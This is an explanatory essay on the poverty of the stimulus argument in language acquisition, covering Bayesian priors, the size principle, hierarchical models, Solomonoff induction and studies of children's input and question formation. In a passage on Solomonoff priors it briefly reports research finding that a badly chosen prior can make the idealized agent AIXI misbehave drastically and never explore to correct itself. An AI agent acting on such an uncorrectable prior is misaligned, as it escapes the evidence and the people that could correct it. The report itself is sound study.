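# Poverty of the stimulus, strong priors and learning from little data

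## What is the poverty of the stimulus argument?

The poverty of the stimulus is the claim that the language children hear is too limited to determine the grammar they acquire, so they must supply something themselves. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have debated it for about half a century, because many of them take it as the best evidence that humans are born with expectations about what a language can be like. The linguist Noam Chomsky named the argument and popularized its standard example, the English yes/no question.

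A child who has heard many pairs like "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" could sum them up in a short rule: move the first auxiliary (a small verb such as "is", "can" or "will") to the front. But "The man who is tall is happy" has two auxiliaries, and the rule turns it into "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker would accept. To form the right question, "Is the man who is tall happy?", a speaker has to move the auxiliary of the main clause and leave the one inside "the man who is tall" in place. That phrase can be any length, so counting words from the left can't reliably locate the main auxiliary. The speaker has to treat the phrase as a unit. Chomsky drew from such cases the general principle of structure dependence, which is that rules of grammar apply to phrases and clauses, never to positions in a string of words.

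The first-auxiliary rule and the main-auxiliary rule agree on every simple question, and most questions a child hears are simple. Other rules also agree with them on some of these questions. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, mention fronting the last auxiliary, the auxiliary that most closely follows a noun, or the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. All of these work for "The man is happy", where "is" is the third word. A learner that relied on data alone would need data to eliminate each wrong rule, including the prime-number rule, which nobody thinks children consider.

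### The argument in steps

For a long time writers stated the argument rather badly. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, a critical study, list thirteen separate facts that authors had mixed together under the one name, from the speed at which children learn to the slips of the tongue they overhear. Without the extras, it runs like this:

1. Adult speakers of English form questions with the main-auxiliary rule, so this is what a child has to learn.
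2. Many other rules fit the questions a child is likely to hear, and the right rule is not the simplest of them.
3. The sentences that would separate the right rule from its rivals are absent from what the child hears, or too rare to count on.
4. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
5. So something besides the data steers them there, and it must come from the children.

The remark about simplicity in step 2 matters because if the right rule were also the simplest, a child could pick the simplest rule that fits, as people do in other guessing tasks, and there would be no puzzle. Laurence and Margolis (2001), who defend the argument in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, stress that grammar does not work this way. They cite the psychologist Karin Stromswold, who counted 23 English auxiliaries. These allow more than 10^22 orderings, of which 99 are grammatical. The figure gives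 some idea of the size of the search, though a cautious child who stays close to what she has heard would never consider most of those orderings.

Chomsky called the first-auxiliary rule "simpler and more elementary". On this view, as Dupre explains in *Innateness and Language*, the rule requires only a sense of word order, which a mind needs for other purposes anyway, while the main-auxiliary rule requires notions such as clause and subject. This reasoning looks weak, because what counts as simple depends on the notions a learner already has. A child who already hears "the man who is tall" as one unit, perhaps because it picks out one man, may find the main-auxiliary rule just as easy. The nativist will then ask how she learned to hear such units. The linguist Howard Lasnik, whom Dupre quotes, thinks that even "word" is a highly abstract notion, and that the big step in learning a language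 is from noise to words.

Step 5 also doesn't mention language. It establishes only that children contribute something, so Dupre adds a separate premise, that the contribution is specific to language, before concluding on the nativist's behalf that language is innate. Other versions of the argument take fewer steps. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it as moving from the observation that it is "not obvious" how a general learning procedure could succeed to the conclusion that learners must have linguistic biases. That is a large inference, and a critic can accept everything about the missing data and still reject it. Critics can also dispute earlier steps, by denying that children learn the rule linguists credit them with, that the data are so thin, or that general learning is so weak.

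### What counts as evidence

Whether the data are sparse depends on what counts as data. *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* (Pearl, 2021) sorts evidence by whether it shows what the language allows (positive) or forbids (negative), and by whether it is direct or indirect.

Direct positive evidence is an example of the construction the child has to learn, such as a parent asking "Is the man who is tall happy?" Indirect positive evidence is an example of a related construction. In "That book, I liked", a phrase has moved to the front of the sentence, much as "what" has in "What did you like?", so a child who hears one might learn something about the other. Direct negative evidence is correction, as when a parent replies, "No, honey, you can't say that." Parents rarely do this, and children mostly seem to ignore it.

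Indirect negative evidence is the inference that a form is not allowed because it has not appeared where it would have been expected. A child who has heard thousands of questions, but never one like "Is the man who tall is happy?", might start to suspect that such questions are not allowed. Pearl also includes recasts in this category, in which a parent repeats a child's faulty sentence in its correct form. The child then has to work out that the parent meant to replace her sentence, not just continue the conversation.

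Researchers have often described children as learning mainly, or only, from direct positive evidence. If indirect evidence also counts, the stimulus is richer, even though the child hears the same sentences. But evidence only helps children who can use it. Pearl points out that a toddler may not be able to process a clause nested inside two others, even if it would settle the question for a linguist.

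### Two readings

People who invoke the poverty of the stimulus may mean either that no amount of data would be enough or that the data a child gets are not enough.

The strong reading, that no amount of data would be enough, is an old problem in philosophy. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, treat the argument as essentially David Hume's problem of induction, which is that experience alone can't determine how to generalize beyond it. Any finite set of sentences, however large, fits infinitely many possible languages. This is correct, but it applies to all learning, so it shows only that a learner needs some bias or other.

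A sharper version of the argument concerns rules that permit too much. Suppose a child believes that she may front any auxiliary. Hearing "Is the man who is tall happy?" would refute the first-auxiliary rule but not the any-auxiliary rule, which allows both this question and the ungrammatical one. Lasnik and Lidz make the same point about passives. English speakers can turn "I believe the dog's owner to be hungry" into "The dog's owner is believed to be hungry", but a child cannot learn from hearing the second sentence that moving "the dog" by itself is forbidden. Hearing more grammatical sentences will never contradict a rule that permits them all. Linguists have called this the logical problem of language acquisition. Dupre notes that, despite the name, it rests on the factual assumption that children learn from positive examples only. A learner that could also treat never hearing a kind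 of sentence as evidence against it could reject a rule that permits too much.

On the developmental reading, what actual children hear and can use by a certain age does not determine the grammar they have by then. Chomsky made this claim about questions, writing that someone might go through "a considerable portion of his life" without meeting the relevant sentences. Counting sentences and testing children could show the claim to be false. Pullum and Scholz consider this the version worth arguing about. As they describe it, the decisive sentences exist and a linguist who searched hard enough would find them, but an ordinary child would not hear enough of them.

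Their reason for avoiding the claim that there is no evidence at all comes from the linguist Geoffrey Sampson. A linguist who says that children have no evidence for some fact about English must know that fact somehow. If she learned it from English sentences, the evidence exists. If she says she knows it innately, she has assumed what she set out to prove. Sampson's objection doesn't apply to the weaker claim that the evidence is too scarce for a child to learn from.

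Only the developmental reading can tell us something about children in particular, and under it both sides have a lot to prove. Dupre observes that an opponent of nativism has to explain how children learn every part of grammar, while a single child who learned without the evidence would be enough to make the nativist's case. But the nativist has to show in each case that the evidence was missing, and Pullum and Scholz complain that linguists had mostly just asserted this.

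### From Plato to 1980

Chomsky developed the argument in stages, which Thomas (2002) traces in *Development of the concept of "the poverty of the stimulus"*. In 1957 he remarked in passing that speakers can produce any number of sentences after "finite and accidental" experience of their language. In his 1959 review of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, he faulted Skinner for neglecting what the learner contributes, but he did not claim that the input was poor. As late as 1962 he described the child's data as "a sufficiently large and representative set of utterances", and was willing to suppose that children get some information about which sentences are inadmissible. His tone changed in 1965 with *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, where he allowed in a footnote that the data might be deficient in various ways, and by 1968 he was calling the evidence "very restricted and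 degenerate". His 1975 discussion of the question example became the model for later writers.

Scholars usually trace the phrase to Chomsky's *Rules and Representations* (1980), though Lasnik and Lidz credit a 1978 text. Thomas finds it an odd name for the theory it serves. In Chomsky's view, the child needs little from her surroundings and gets all of it.

In 1980 Chomsky called the argument a variant of a classical one, naming Socrates and Descartes, and in 1986 he called the general puzzle of how people come to know so much from so little "Plato's problem". In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry until the boy sees how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. Socrates infers that the boy's soul already had the knowledge before birth. Chomsky makes the same kind of inference but attributes the knowledge to biology instead of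 an earlier life. The parallel is loose, because anyone can in principle reach a truth of geometry by reasoning, but a child can't work out where English puts its auxiliaries by reasoning alone.

### What both camps accept

Two terms help describe what children might bring to learning. A prior is how plausible a learner considers each hypothesis before seeing a given set of data. Bayes' rule is a formula from probability theory for combining a prior with that data. An inductive bias is anything in a learner, whether a prior, an architecture or a training method, that makes it favour some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well.

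Neither term means "innate", and Pearl warns against treating them as if they did. A four-year-old working out how to form questions has had years to learn what a phrase is. She has that knowledge before she learns about questions, but she may well have learned it. One then has to explain how she learned about phrases and what she needed in order to do so. This chain of explanations ends at an inborn ability, since children who grow up among speakers learn to talk and kittens raised in the same homes don't.

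Neither side in this debate believes in the blank slate. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who was unsympathetic to nativism, said that even a behaviourist is "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms", a line that Laurence and Margolis quote with approval. Nativists hold that children are born with constraints specific to language, while empiricists hold that general learning abilities, which can be rich, are enough. For example, the psychologist Michael Tomasello, whom Dupre counts among the leading opponents of nativism, credits infants with inborn capacities for finding patterns, understanding other people's minds and cooperating. Pearl suggests that "non-linguistic nativist" would describe such people better, but "empiricist" remains the usual term.

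One remaining dispute is whether the bias is specific to language. Something similar to structure dependence may exist elsewhere in the mind. Dupre thinks stranger rules are better evidence for a bias specific to language. For example, an English speaker can say "Selim will sell his car and his bike" but cannot ask "What will Selim sell his car and?", and it is hard to think of a similar restriction outside language.

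Researchers also disagree about how strong the child's bias is. Lasnik and Lidz hold that children never consider certain hypotheses, so they need no evidence against them. A weaker bias would only make some rules less plausible at the outset, and enough data could overcome it.

Nativists also have to explain how the bias they attribute to newborns evolved, which gets harder the more they attribute. Pearl describes modelling work by Simon Kirby that makes the good fit between children and languages less surprising. When data are ambiguous, children settle on the grammar that suits their biases, then grow up and produce the data for the next generation, so the language drifts towards what children find easy. Dupre objects that some languages are too young for this to have happened. Deaf children in households without a sign language invent gesture systems with many of the structural properties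 of spoken languages, and a full language grew out of such systems in Nicaragua within living memory. These cases suggest that children contribute a lot of structure, but, as Dupre acknowledges, showing that the contribution is specific to language takes further argument.

### From grammar to people

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, are relevant to the dispute because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, they have no language-specific knowledge or biases before training. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) describes the relevant test, which is to find a general-purpose learner that comes to prefer the constraints linguists describe without having them built in. Early results are mixed. Yang and colleagues found that models trained on only 10 million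 words did better than chance on classic poverty of the stimulus cases, but learned less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew.

The argument also raises a question about AI. If the right prior lets a child learn a grammar from little data, could the right prior also let a machine work out what people believe or want from a few remarks or traces of their actions?

The answer may well differ between an AI trained on human text and one kept from it. The familiar kind has been trained on billions of words by and about people before it encounters any particular stranger. It therefore has plenty of data about people in general, even if it has little about the stranger, and its prior is of the sort Pearl describes, which the learner acquired earlier. An AI kept from human text, as some safety researchers have proposed, would have only the biases that came from its design and its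 other training, and a bias reduces the data a learner needs only when it suits the subject. Children's biases suit human grammar either because evolution shaped the children or because generations of children shaped the languages. It is much less clear what would make this AI's biases suit human minds.

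## How can a prior make a few observations decisive?

A bias that suits the subject saves data, and probability theory lets us calculate how much. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest when one writes it in odds. (A probability of 1 in 5 means odds of 1 to 4.) For two competing hypotheses,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after seeing the data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the first hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Suppose someone tosses a coin to find out whether it has two heads, and it lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and an ordinary coin does so half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds that the coin has two heads double. They double again with each further head.

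Evidence multiplies the odds, so it can be measured in doublings, each of which is one bit. A hypothesis with a prior of 1 in a million needs about 20 bits to reach even odds, because 2^20 is about a million. For the coin, that means 20 heads in a row. If each observation is four times as probable under the hypothesis as under its rivals, it provides 2 bits, and ten observations are enough. The prior changes the starting odds but not how much evidence each observation provides, so a hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 16 needs only about 4 bits, or two of these observations. To reach odds of 1,000 to 1, both hypotheses need about 10 more bits, or five more observations, for totals of fifteen and seven.

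Bits add up in this way only when the observations are independent. A child who hears a recording of one sentence twenty times does not get twenty sentences' worth of evidence. An observation that both hypotheses predict equally well adds zero bits, however often it occurs. For example, "Is the man happy?" does not help a child choose between the first-auxiliary and the main-auxiliary rule.

### The size principle

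A few examples can provide many bits of evidence when some hypotheses predict the data much more sharply than others. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with a guessing game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A computer program accepts only some of the numbers up to 100. The player sees a few numbers, chosen at random from those the program accepts, and rates how likely it is to accept others. After seeing only the number 16, Tenenbaum's eight players gave vague ratings, with 8 a bit more likely than 9 and 17 more likely than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0.

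This is not logically required, since "even numbers" also fits all four examples. But if the program accepted all fifty even numbers up to 100 and chose examples at random, each number would have probability 1/50. If it accepted only the six powers of two from 2 to 64, each would have probability 1/6. Over four examples, the likelihood ratio in favour of "powers of two" is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800. A player who at first thought "even" ten times as plausible as "powers of two" should now favour "powers of two" by about 480 to 1. After only the first example, the same player would still have favoured "even" by 1.2 to 1.

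Under the size principle, when examples come at random from a concept, narrower hypotheses that fit them gain probability over broader ones with each example. The learner in Tenenbaum's model averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After one example, many hypotheses still have some weight, so the predictions are blurred, but after four well-chosen examples a single hypothesis has nearly all of it. Tenenbaum found the same sharpening when people learned made-up words for photographed objects.

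By itself, though, the size principle would lead to absurd conclusions. The narrowest hypothesis that fits the data is that the program accepts only 2, 8, 16 and 64. The data are (6/4)^4, or about 5, times as likely under this hypothesis as under "powers of two". Only a prior can rule it out. Tenenbaum gave half of the prior probability to some thirty mathematical properties, such as "even" and "multiples of ten", and the other half to the roughly 5,000 unbroken ranges of numbers between 1 and 100. He gave none to "powers of two except 4 and 32", which is the same set as 2, 8, 16 and 64. His full model accounted for 91% of the variation in players' ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the narrowest hypothesis on his list accounted for 47%.

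Eight players is a small sample, and later evidence supports the prior more firmly than the size principle. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested similar models on a public dataset of human answers to 255 sets of examples. They measured how far each model's answers diverged from people's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The standard model scored 0.36, and a version without the size principle did slightly better, at 0.33. A version without the prior, which chose the hypothesis that made the examples most probable, scored 0.66. Part of the result may be because some sets contained only one number, where the size principle would have little effect. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the principle more directly and found support for it across a varied collection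 of datasets.

The principle also depends on where the examples come from. If the player herself proposes 16, 8, 2 and 64, the program is certain to answer "yes" each time whether the concept is "even" or "powers of two". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the same four numbers no longer favour the narrower concept.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Gathering more data cannot remove the need for a prior, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before a fixed date, say 1 January 2100, and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict these observations equally well, so the observations provide zero bits of evidence for one over the other, however many emeralds people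 have examined. The two hypotheses disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before 2100.

Simplicity is relative here, as it was with the auxiliary rules. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before the date, otherwise green) would need the date to define "green".

Computer scientists have proved related results, which they call no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with an example. Each morning you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Whatever method you use, you will make no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged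 over all eight, every method is wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of what past mornings suggest.

David Wolpert, who proved the best-known versions of the theorem in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving every history equal weight in that average. Someone who treats all eight histories as equally probable must hold that, after two tasty breakfasts, the third still has only a 50% chance of being tasty. She has therefore assumed that the past is no evidence about the future, and no method can learn under that assumption. This objection seems right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept one lesson of the theorem, that any procedure that turns data alone into predictions must favour some histories over others.

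A single bias towards simplicity may be enough for many subjects. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that nearly all the datasets in Wolpert's average have no pattern, so no short program could reproduce them, while real datasets are highly compressible. They turned tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks still generalized, although the tables had no spatial structure. Even untrained language models with random weights gave higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences than to complex ones. A general bias towards simplicity is consistent with the theorem, because it would not help a learner in a world without patterns.

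### Learning what to expect

A learner can also acquire a prior from experience, as in another of Goodman's examples. You empty several bags of marbles from a stack and find that each holds either only black marbles or only white ones. You then draw one black marble from a new bag. Normally you would learn little about a bag from one marble, but now you expect the rest to be black. You have learned what Goodman called an overhypothesis, a belief about what kind of hypotheses to expect. Here, the overhypothesis is that each bag contains only one colour.

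Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a model with three levels. At the bottom is the share of black marbles in each bag. The middle level describes the whole stack with two numbers: β, the average share of black marbles, and α, which is near zero when each bag is nearly uniform and large when every bag has roughly the same mixture. At the top is a weak expectation about α and β, which the researchers set in advance. The model works out the two lower levels together. For given values of α and β, one black marble from a new bag makes the expected share of black marbles in that bag

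(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

If β is 0.5, this comes to 0.75 when α is 1 and 0.99 when α is 0.02. The second figure matches the model's prediction after training on ten all-black and ten all-white bags. A comparison model that could not learn about the stack predicted 0.75 regardless of the earlier bags. When the earlier bags were mixed, with about a quarter of their marbles black, the inferred α was large and one black marble barely changed the estimate.

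People seem to reason in a similar way. In a 1983 study that Kemp and colleagues used as a test, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Most concluded that nearly all the tribe had brown skin, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. They explained that skin colour varies little within a tribe and body weight varies a lot.

The model also predicts that a learner who can draw 64 marbles in all will learn an overhypothesis best by drawing two from each of 32 bags. If she draws 32 from each of two bags, she will know those two bags very well but hardly know the stack. If she draws one from each of 64 bags, she learns nothing about whether bags are uniform, because she never sees two marbles from the same bag. With two marbles from each of 32 bags, she may be surer about bags in general than about any particular bag. *Mental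 Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, calls the advantage of learning at the higher level the "blessing of abstraction" and says it partly explains how people can learn a great deal from seemingly little data.

In the simulation that matched the tribe study, a single observation from the new tribe was informative because the model had already received data on 20 members of each of 20 other tribes, or 400 observations in all.

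The top level also has to come from somewhere, and Kemp and colleagues accept that some overhypotheses must be innate, which a nativist might call a concession. They suggest adding levels until the knowledge at the top is simple or general enough to be plausibly inborn. The expectation at the top of the marble model is only that categories may be more or less uniform, which is not specific to language.

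### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose a learner faces about a million hypotheses. If she considers them all equally plausible, the true one needs 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Suppose instead that she gives half of her prior to a favourite and spreads the other half over the rest. The favourite now needs no evidence, and if it is false, the true hypothesis needs 21 bits. She therefore needs 20 fewer bits if her favourite is true and only one more if it is false. But if she is so sure of her favourite that she gives every other hypothesis a prior of only 2^-200, a true hypothesis among the others needs 200 bits, or a hundred observations at 2 bits each. The extra confidence helps her very little when she is right, and when she is wrong she needs almost ten times as much evidence.

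When each observation carries less than 2 bits, the learner needs more of them. Suppose the program in the number game accepts every power of two up to 64 except 32. Each example favours this five-member concept over the full six by a factor of only 6/5, or about a quarter of a bit. A player who thought the exception a million times less plausible than the full set would need about 76 examples to reach even odds, and the evidence would be that 32 had not appeared. If her prior odds on the exception were 1 to 2^200, she would need about 760. If her prior on the exception were zero, she would expect 32 forever, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence and the product would always be zero.

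Nativists who hold that children never consider certain rules in effect give those rules a prior of zero. A child with such a prior could never learn one of these rules, even if she were born into a community that used it.

If a learner's prior on the true hypothesis is above zero, its total extra loss compared with someone who knew the truth from the start has an upper limit. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof in *Solomonoff induction*. The proof uses log loss, which is the logarithm of one over the probability the learner gave to what actually happened, added up over all its predictions. The learner's probability for a whole sequence of data is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses. One term in the sum is w, the prior on the true hypothesis, times the probability that the true hypothesis gives the sequence, so the sum cannot be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms shows that the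 extra loss is at most log(1/w). For a prior of 2^-200, this is 200 bits over the whole sequence, however long it is.

Goldblum and colleagues use a related bound for error rates, in which the data needed also grow with the logarithm of one over the prior. Suppose we want to be 95% sure that a hypothesis's error rate on new cases is at most ten percentage points above its error rate on the cases already seen. By their formula, a hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 16 needs about 290 examples, one with a prior of 1 in a million about 840, and one with a prior of 2^-200 about 7,100. These guarantees cover the worst case, so a learner may do well with far fewer examples.

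A strong prior speeds up learning only if it is right, and getting it right takes information. Singling out one hypothesis in a million takes about 20 bits. If a learner starts with the true hypothesis at even odds, then barring a lucky guess, it must have got that information beforehand. A child could have got it from evolution or earlier experience, and a machine from earlier data or from a designer who knew the subject, as Tenenbaum did when he chose the hypotheses for his number game.

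### Simplicity as a prior

A single prior might suit every subject. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a candidate, a precise version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) recommends it as a better starting point than Wolpert's uniform average.

The data can be written as a string of zeros and ones, and every computer program that could print such a string can be treated as a hypothesis. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string is the total weight of all the shortest-form programs whose output begins with it. This is roughly the chance that a computer would print the string if coin tosses determined its program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string that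 starts with ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever takes two lines of Python. A program that prints ten zeros and then ones is longer because it must also count. If it is 20 bits longer, it starts out about a million times less plausible. Both programs fit the ten zeros, so the learner relies on the prior and predicts another zero.

If any computable process generates the data, Solomonoff's predictions will almost certainly converge on the true probabilities. For a sequence with no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds the number of wrong predictions by the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Solomonoff's method therefore makes at most about 200 mistakes on a pattern with a 200-bit program.

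Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the result. The proof requires only that every computable hypothesis has a prior above zero, and other sets of weights also meet that condition. This is correct, but there are infinitely many hypotheses and their weights cannot add up to more than 1, so nearly all of them must get tiny weights. Any prior therefore has to favor some hypotheses over others, and program length is at least a principled way to choose which, though it depends on the language the program is written in.

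Defenders of the method reply that any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other with the help of an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Switching languages therefore changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. The constant stops mattering with enough data, but it can matter more than anything else when data is scarce. An interpreter of 1,000 bits could offset 500 observations at 2 bits each, and nothing limits how long an interpreter may be. Neth describes a "gruesome" machine on which ten zeros followed by ones is simpler than zeros forever. After ten zeros, a learner that used this machine would confidently expect a one.

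*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short string one can always pick a language that predicts any chosen continuation. It recommends putting existing knowledge, ideally all of science, before the new data. This works, but the learner then has a great deal of data. Another idea is to put a prior on the languages, much as Kemp and colleagues put one on stacks of marbles. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if this prior covers all universal machines, the result is another ordinary Solomonoff prior, so someone still has to choose the weights.

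The choice of language is more dangerous for a learner that also acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealized agent that picks its actions using a prior of this kind, and found that a bad choice can make it misbehave drastically. A passive predictor receives the data that will correct it without having to look for them, but an agent may never look because its prior discourages it from doing so.

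Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because no algorithm can compute it. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam found in 1963 shows why. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we compute the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, then write down 1 if that probability is below a half and 0 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence, since it can run the predictor. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above a half, however many bits it has already received. So every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Since Solomonoff's method doesn't fail on any computable sequence, it can't be computable.

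Programmers can approximate Solomonoff's prior, for example by giving up the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth objects that this undermines the answer to the language problem. Each computable approximation gives some computable sequence a prior of zero, and different approximations may exclude different sequences. Two learners using different approximations may therefore disagree forever, even on the same data. Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior is nearly empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of language and time limit. He thinks designers would do better to ask which kinds of data their learner's bias suits.

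## Do children hear too little to learn grammar without inborn structure?

On the developmental reading of the argument, the answer depends on how much evidence children get and how much they need. Recordings of families at home give a rough idea of how much they get, but how much they need is harder to estimate because it depends on the child's prior.

### How much children hear

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects three estimates of how many words a child hears by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million.

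The first estimate comes from the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who recorded 42 families in Kansas for an hour a month. Parents in professional families said about 2,150 words an hour to their children, and parents on welfare about 620. At 14 hours a day for five years, that comes to roughly 55 million and 16 million words. But only six of the families were on welfare, and people may talk differently with an observer in the room. For the second estimate, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) had children wear small recorders all day, and software counted the adult words nearby. The third estimate, from the psychologist Michael Frank (2023), is a range that includes the other two.

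Researchers also disagree about which words to count. Douglas Sperry and colleagues (2019) studied five American communities and found large differences between families of similar income. They argued that counting only what the main caregiver says to the child leaves out much of what poorer children hear, such as speech from other relatives and conversations between adults.

Differences between cultures may be larger still. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues (2019) found that the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, spoke to small children for less than a minute per daylight hour. Marisa Casillas and colleagues (2020) measured under four minutes an hour of speech to children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, although the children overheard much more. The Tseltal children still began to say words and combine them at about the usual ages. Either overheard speech helps children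 learn language, or they need much less speech than a talkative American family provides.

If the average sentence is five words long, a child hears between 1 million and 12 million sentences by age five. Since children hear so much language, a nativist has to show that what they hear contains too few sentences of the kind needed to learn grammar without inborn structure.

### Questions for a doll

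The argument also requires that children arrive at the right rule. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested this with 30 children aged from three years two months to five years eleven months. One experimenter operated a doll of the *Star Wars* character Jabba the Hutt. The other showed the child a picture and said, for example, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The child asked the question, Jabba answered yes or no, and the child pretended to feed him if his answer was appropriate.

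All six test sentences had a relative clause in the subject, such as "who is watching Mickey Mouse". A child who used the first-auxiliary rule would therefore say "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

The children asked 168 questions, of which 67 (40%) were ungrammatical. The younger half of the group got 62% wrong and the older half 20%. In 39 of the ungrammatical questions, the child used an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In another 15, the child began a question and then started again, as in "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" But no child moved the auxiliary out of the relative clause, the mistake that the first-auxiliary rule predicts.

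The doubled auxiliaries leave some doubt about which auxiliary the child copied. A child who says "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" might have copied the first "is" to the front and forgotten to delete the original, but nobody can tell because both auxiliaries are "is". Crain and Nakayama therefore called back ten of the children who had made this error and gave them sentences with two different auxiliaries. A child who copied the first auxiliary in "The boy who can see Mickey Mouse is happy" would say "Can the boy who can see Mickey Mouse is happy?" None of the ten did. Three of them also said things like "Is the boy can jump?", which suggests that some children simply put "is" in front of whatever they had heard.

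Only 17 answers in the second experiment were to sentences of this kind, so they are weak evidence. Still, the two experiments together make it fairly clear that children of this age do not form questions with the first-auxiliary rule. Their mistakes probably came from the effort of handling long sentences. In a follow-up with 16 children, Nakayama found that they got 66% of questions right when the relative clause was short and 45% when it was long.

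It is less clear why the children avoided the error. The youngest had already been listening to English for over three years and may have learned what to avoid. Crain and Nakayama also mention the psychologist Steven Pinker's suggestion that children may have a rule against moving words out of clauses that contain information the listener already has, as relative clauses usually do. The experiment's data can't rule this out.

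Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, point out that simple neural networks also avoid the error of taking the auxiliary out of the relative clause, using only the patterns of words in their input. "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" contains the pair "who watching", which adults hardly ever say, so a child might avoid it because it sounds wrong. In the paper's experiments, children occasionally made this error, and even six- and seven-year-olds got only about 65% of such questions right.

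If children make the error rarely rather than never, that fits a strong preference for the right rule better than a prior of zero on the wrong one. A nativist could reply that these few errors are slips of the tongue, which people make even when they know the rule well.

### Counting the decisive sentences

Pullum and Scholz (2002) thought the sentences that separate the two rules were more common than Chomsky claimed. They doubted that a child could reach kindergarten without hearing something like "Will those who are coming raise their hands?" or "Could a tyrannosaurus that was sick kill a triceratops?" They also credited Sampson with noticing that generations of English children have heard the line "Did he who made the lamb make thee?" in William Blake's poem "The Tyger."

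They searched the *Wall Street Journal* to see how common such sentences are. Questions with words like "how" and "when" also move an auxiliary, so these count if the subject contains a clause. The fifteenth question in the newspaper's files was one: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" The 180th was a yes/no question with two visible auxiliaries, "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?"

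Pullum and Scholz also noted, against Chomsky, that if people almost never say such sentences, linguists have little reason to be sure that everyone has learned the same rule. Some adults might have learned the first-auxiliary rule and never had occasion to reveal it. The doll experiments partly answered this objection, at least for children.

The *Wall Street Journal* is not typical of the language toddlers hear. Legate and Yang searched recordings of adults talking to two American children, Nina and Adam. Among 66,871 sentences they found no yes/no questions of the decisive kind and 18 questions with "what" or "where", such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" That is about one sentence in 3,700. Brian MacWhinney, who founded the archive that holds these recordings, later found a single example of the yes/no type in about three million utterances.

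Legate and Yang then asked how many examples would be enough. Nobody knows the number, so they looked for another two-way choice that children settle at about the same age. English-speaking children often leave out subjects ("want cookie") until about their third birthday. Linguists have proposed that children learn to include them from sentences such as "There is a duck", where "there" means nothing and only fills the place of the subject. Such sentences made up 1.2% of a sample of speech to children. German and Dutch children learn a rule about the verb's position at around the same age, from sentences that also make up about 1.2% of the total. In French, 7% of sentences show where the verb goes, and children learn this by about 18 months.

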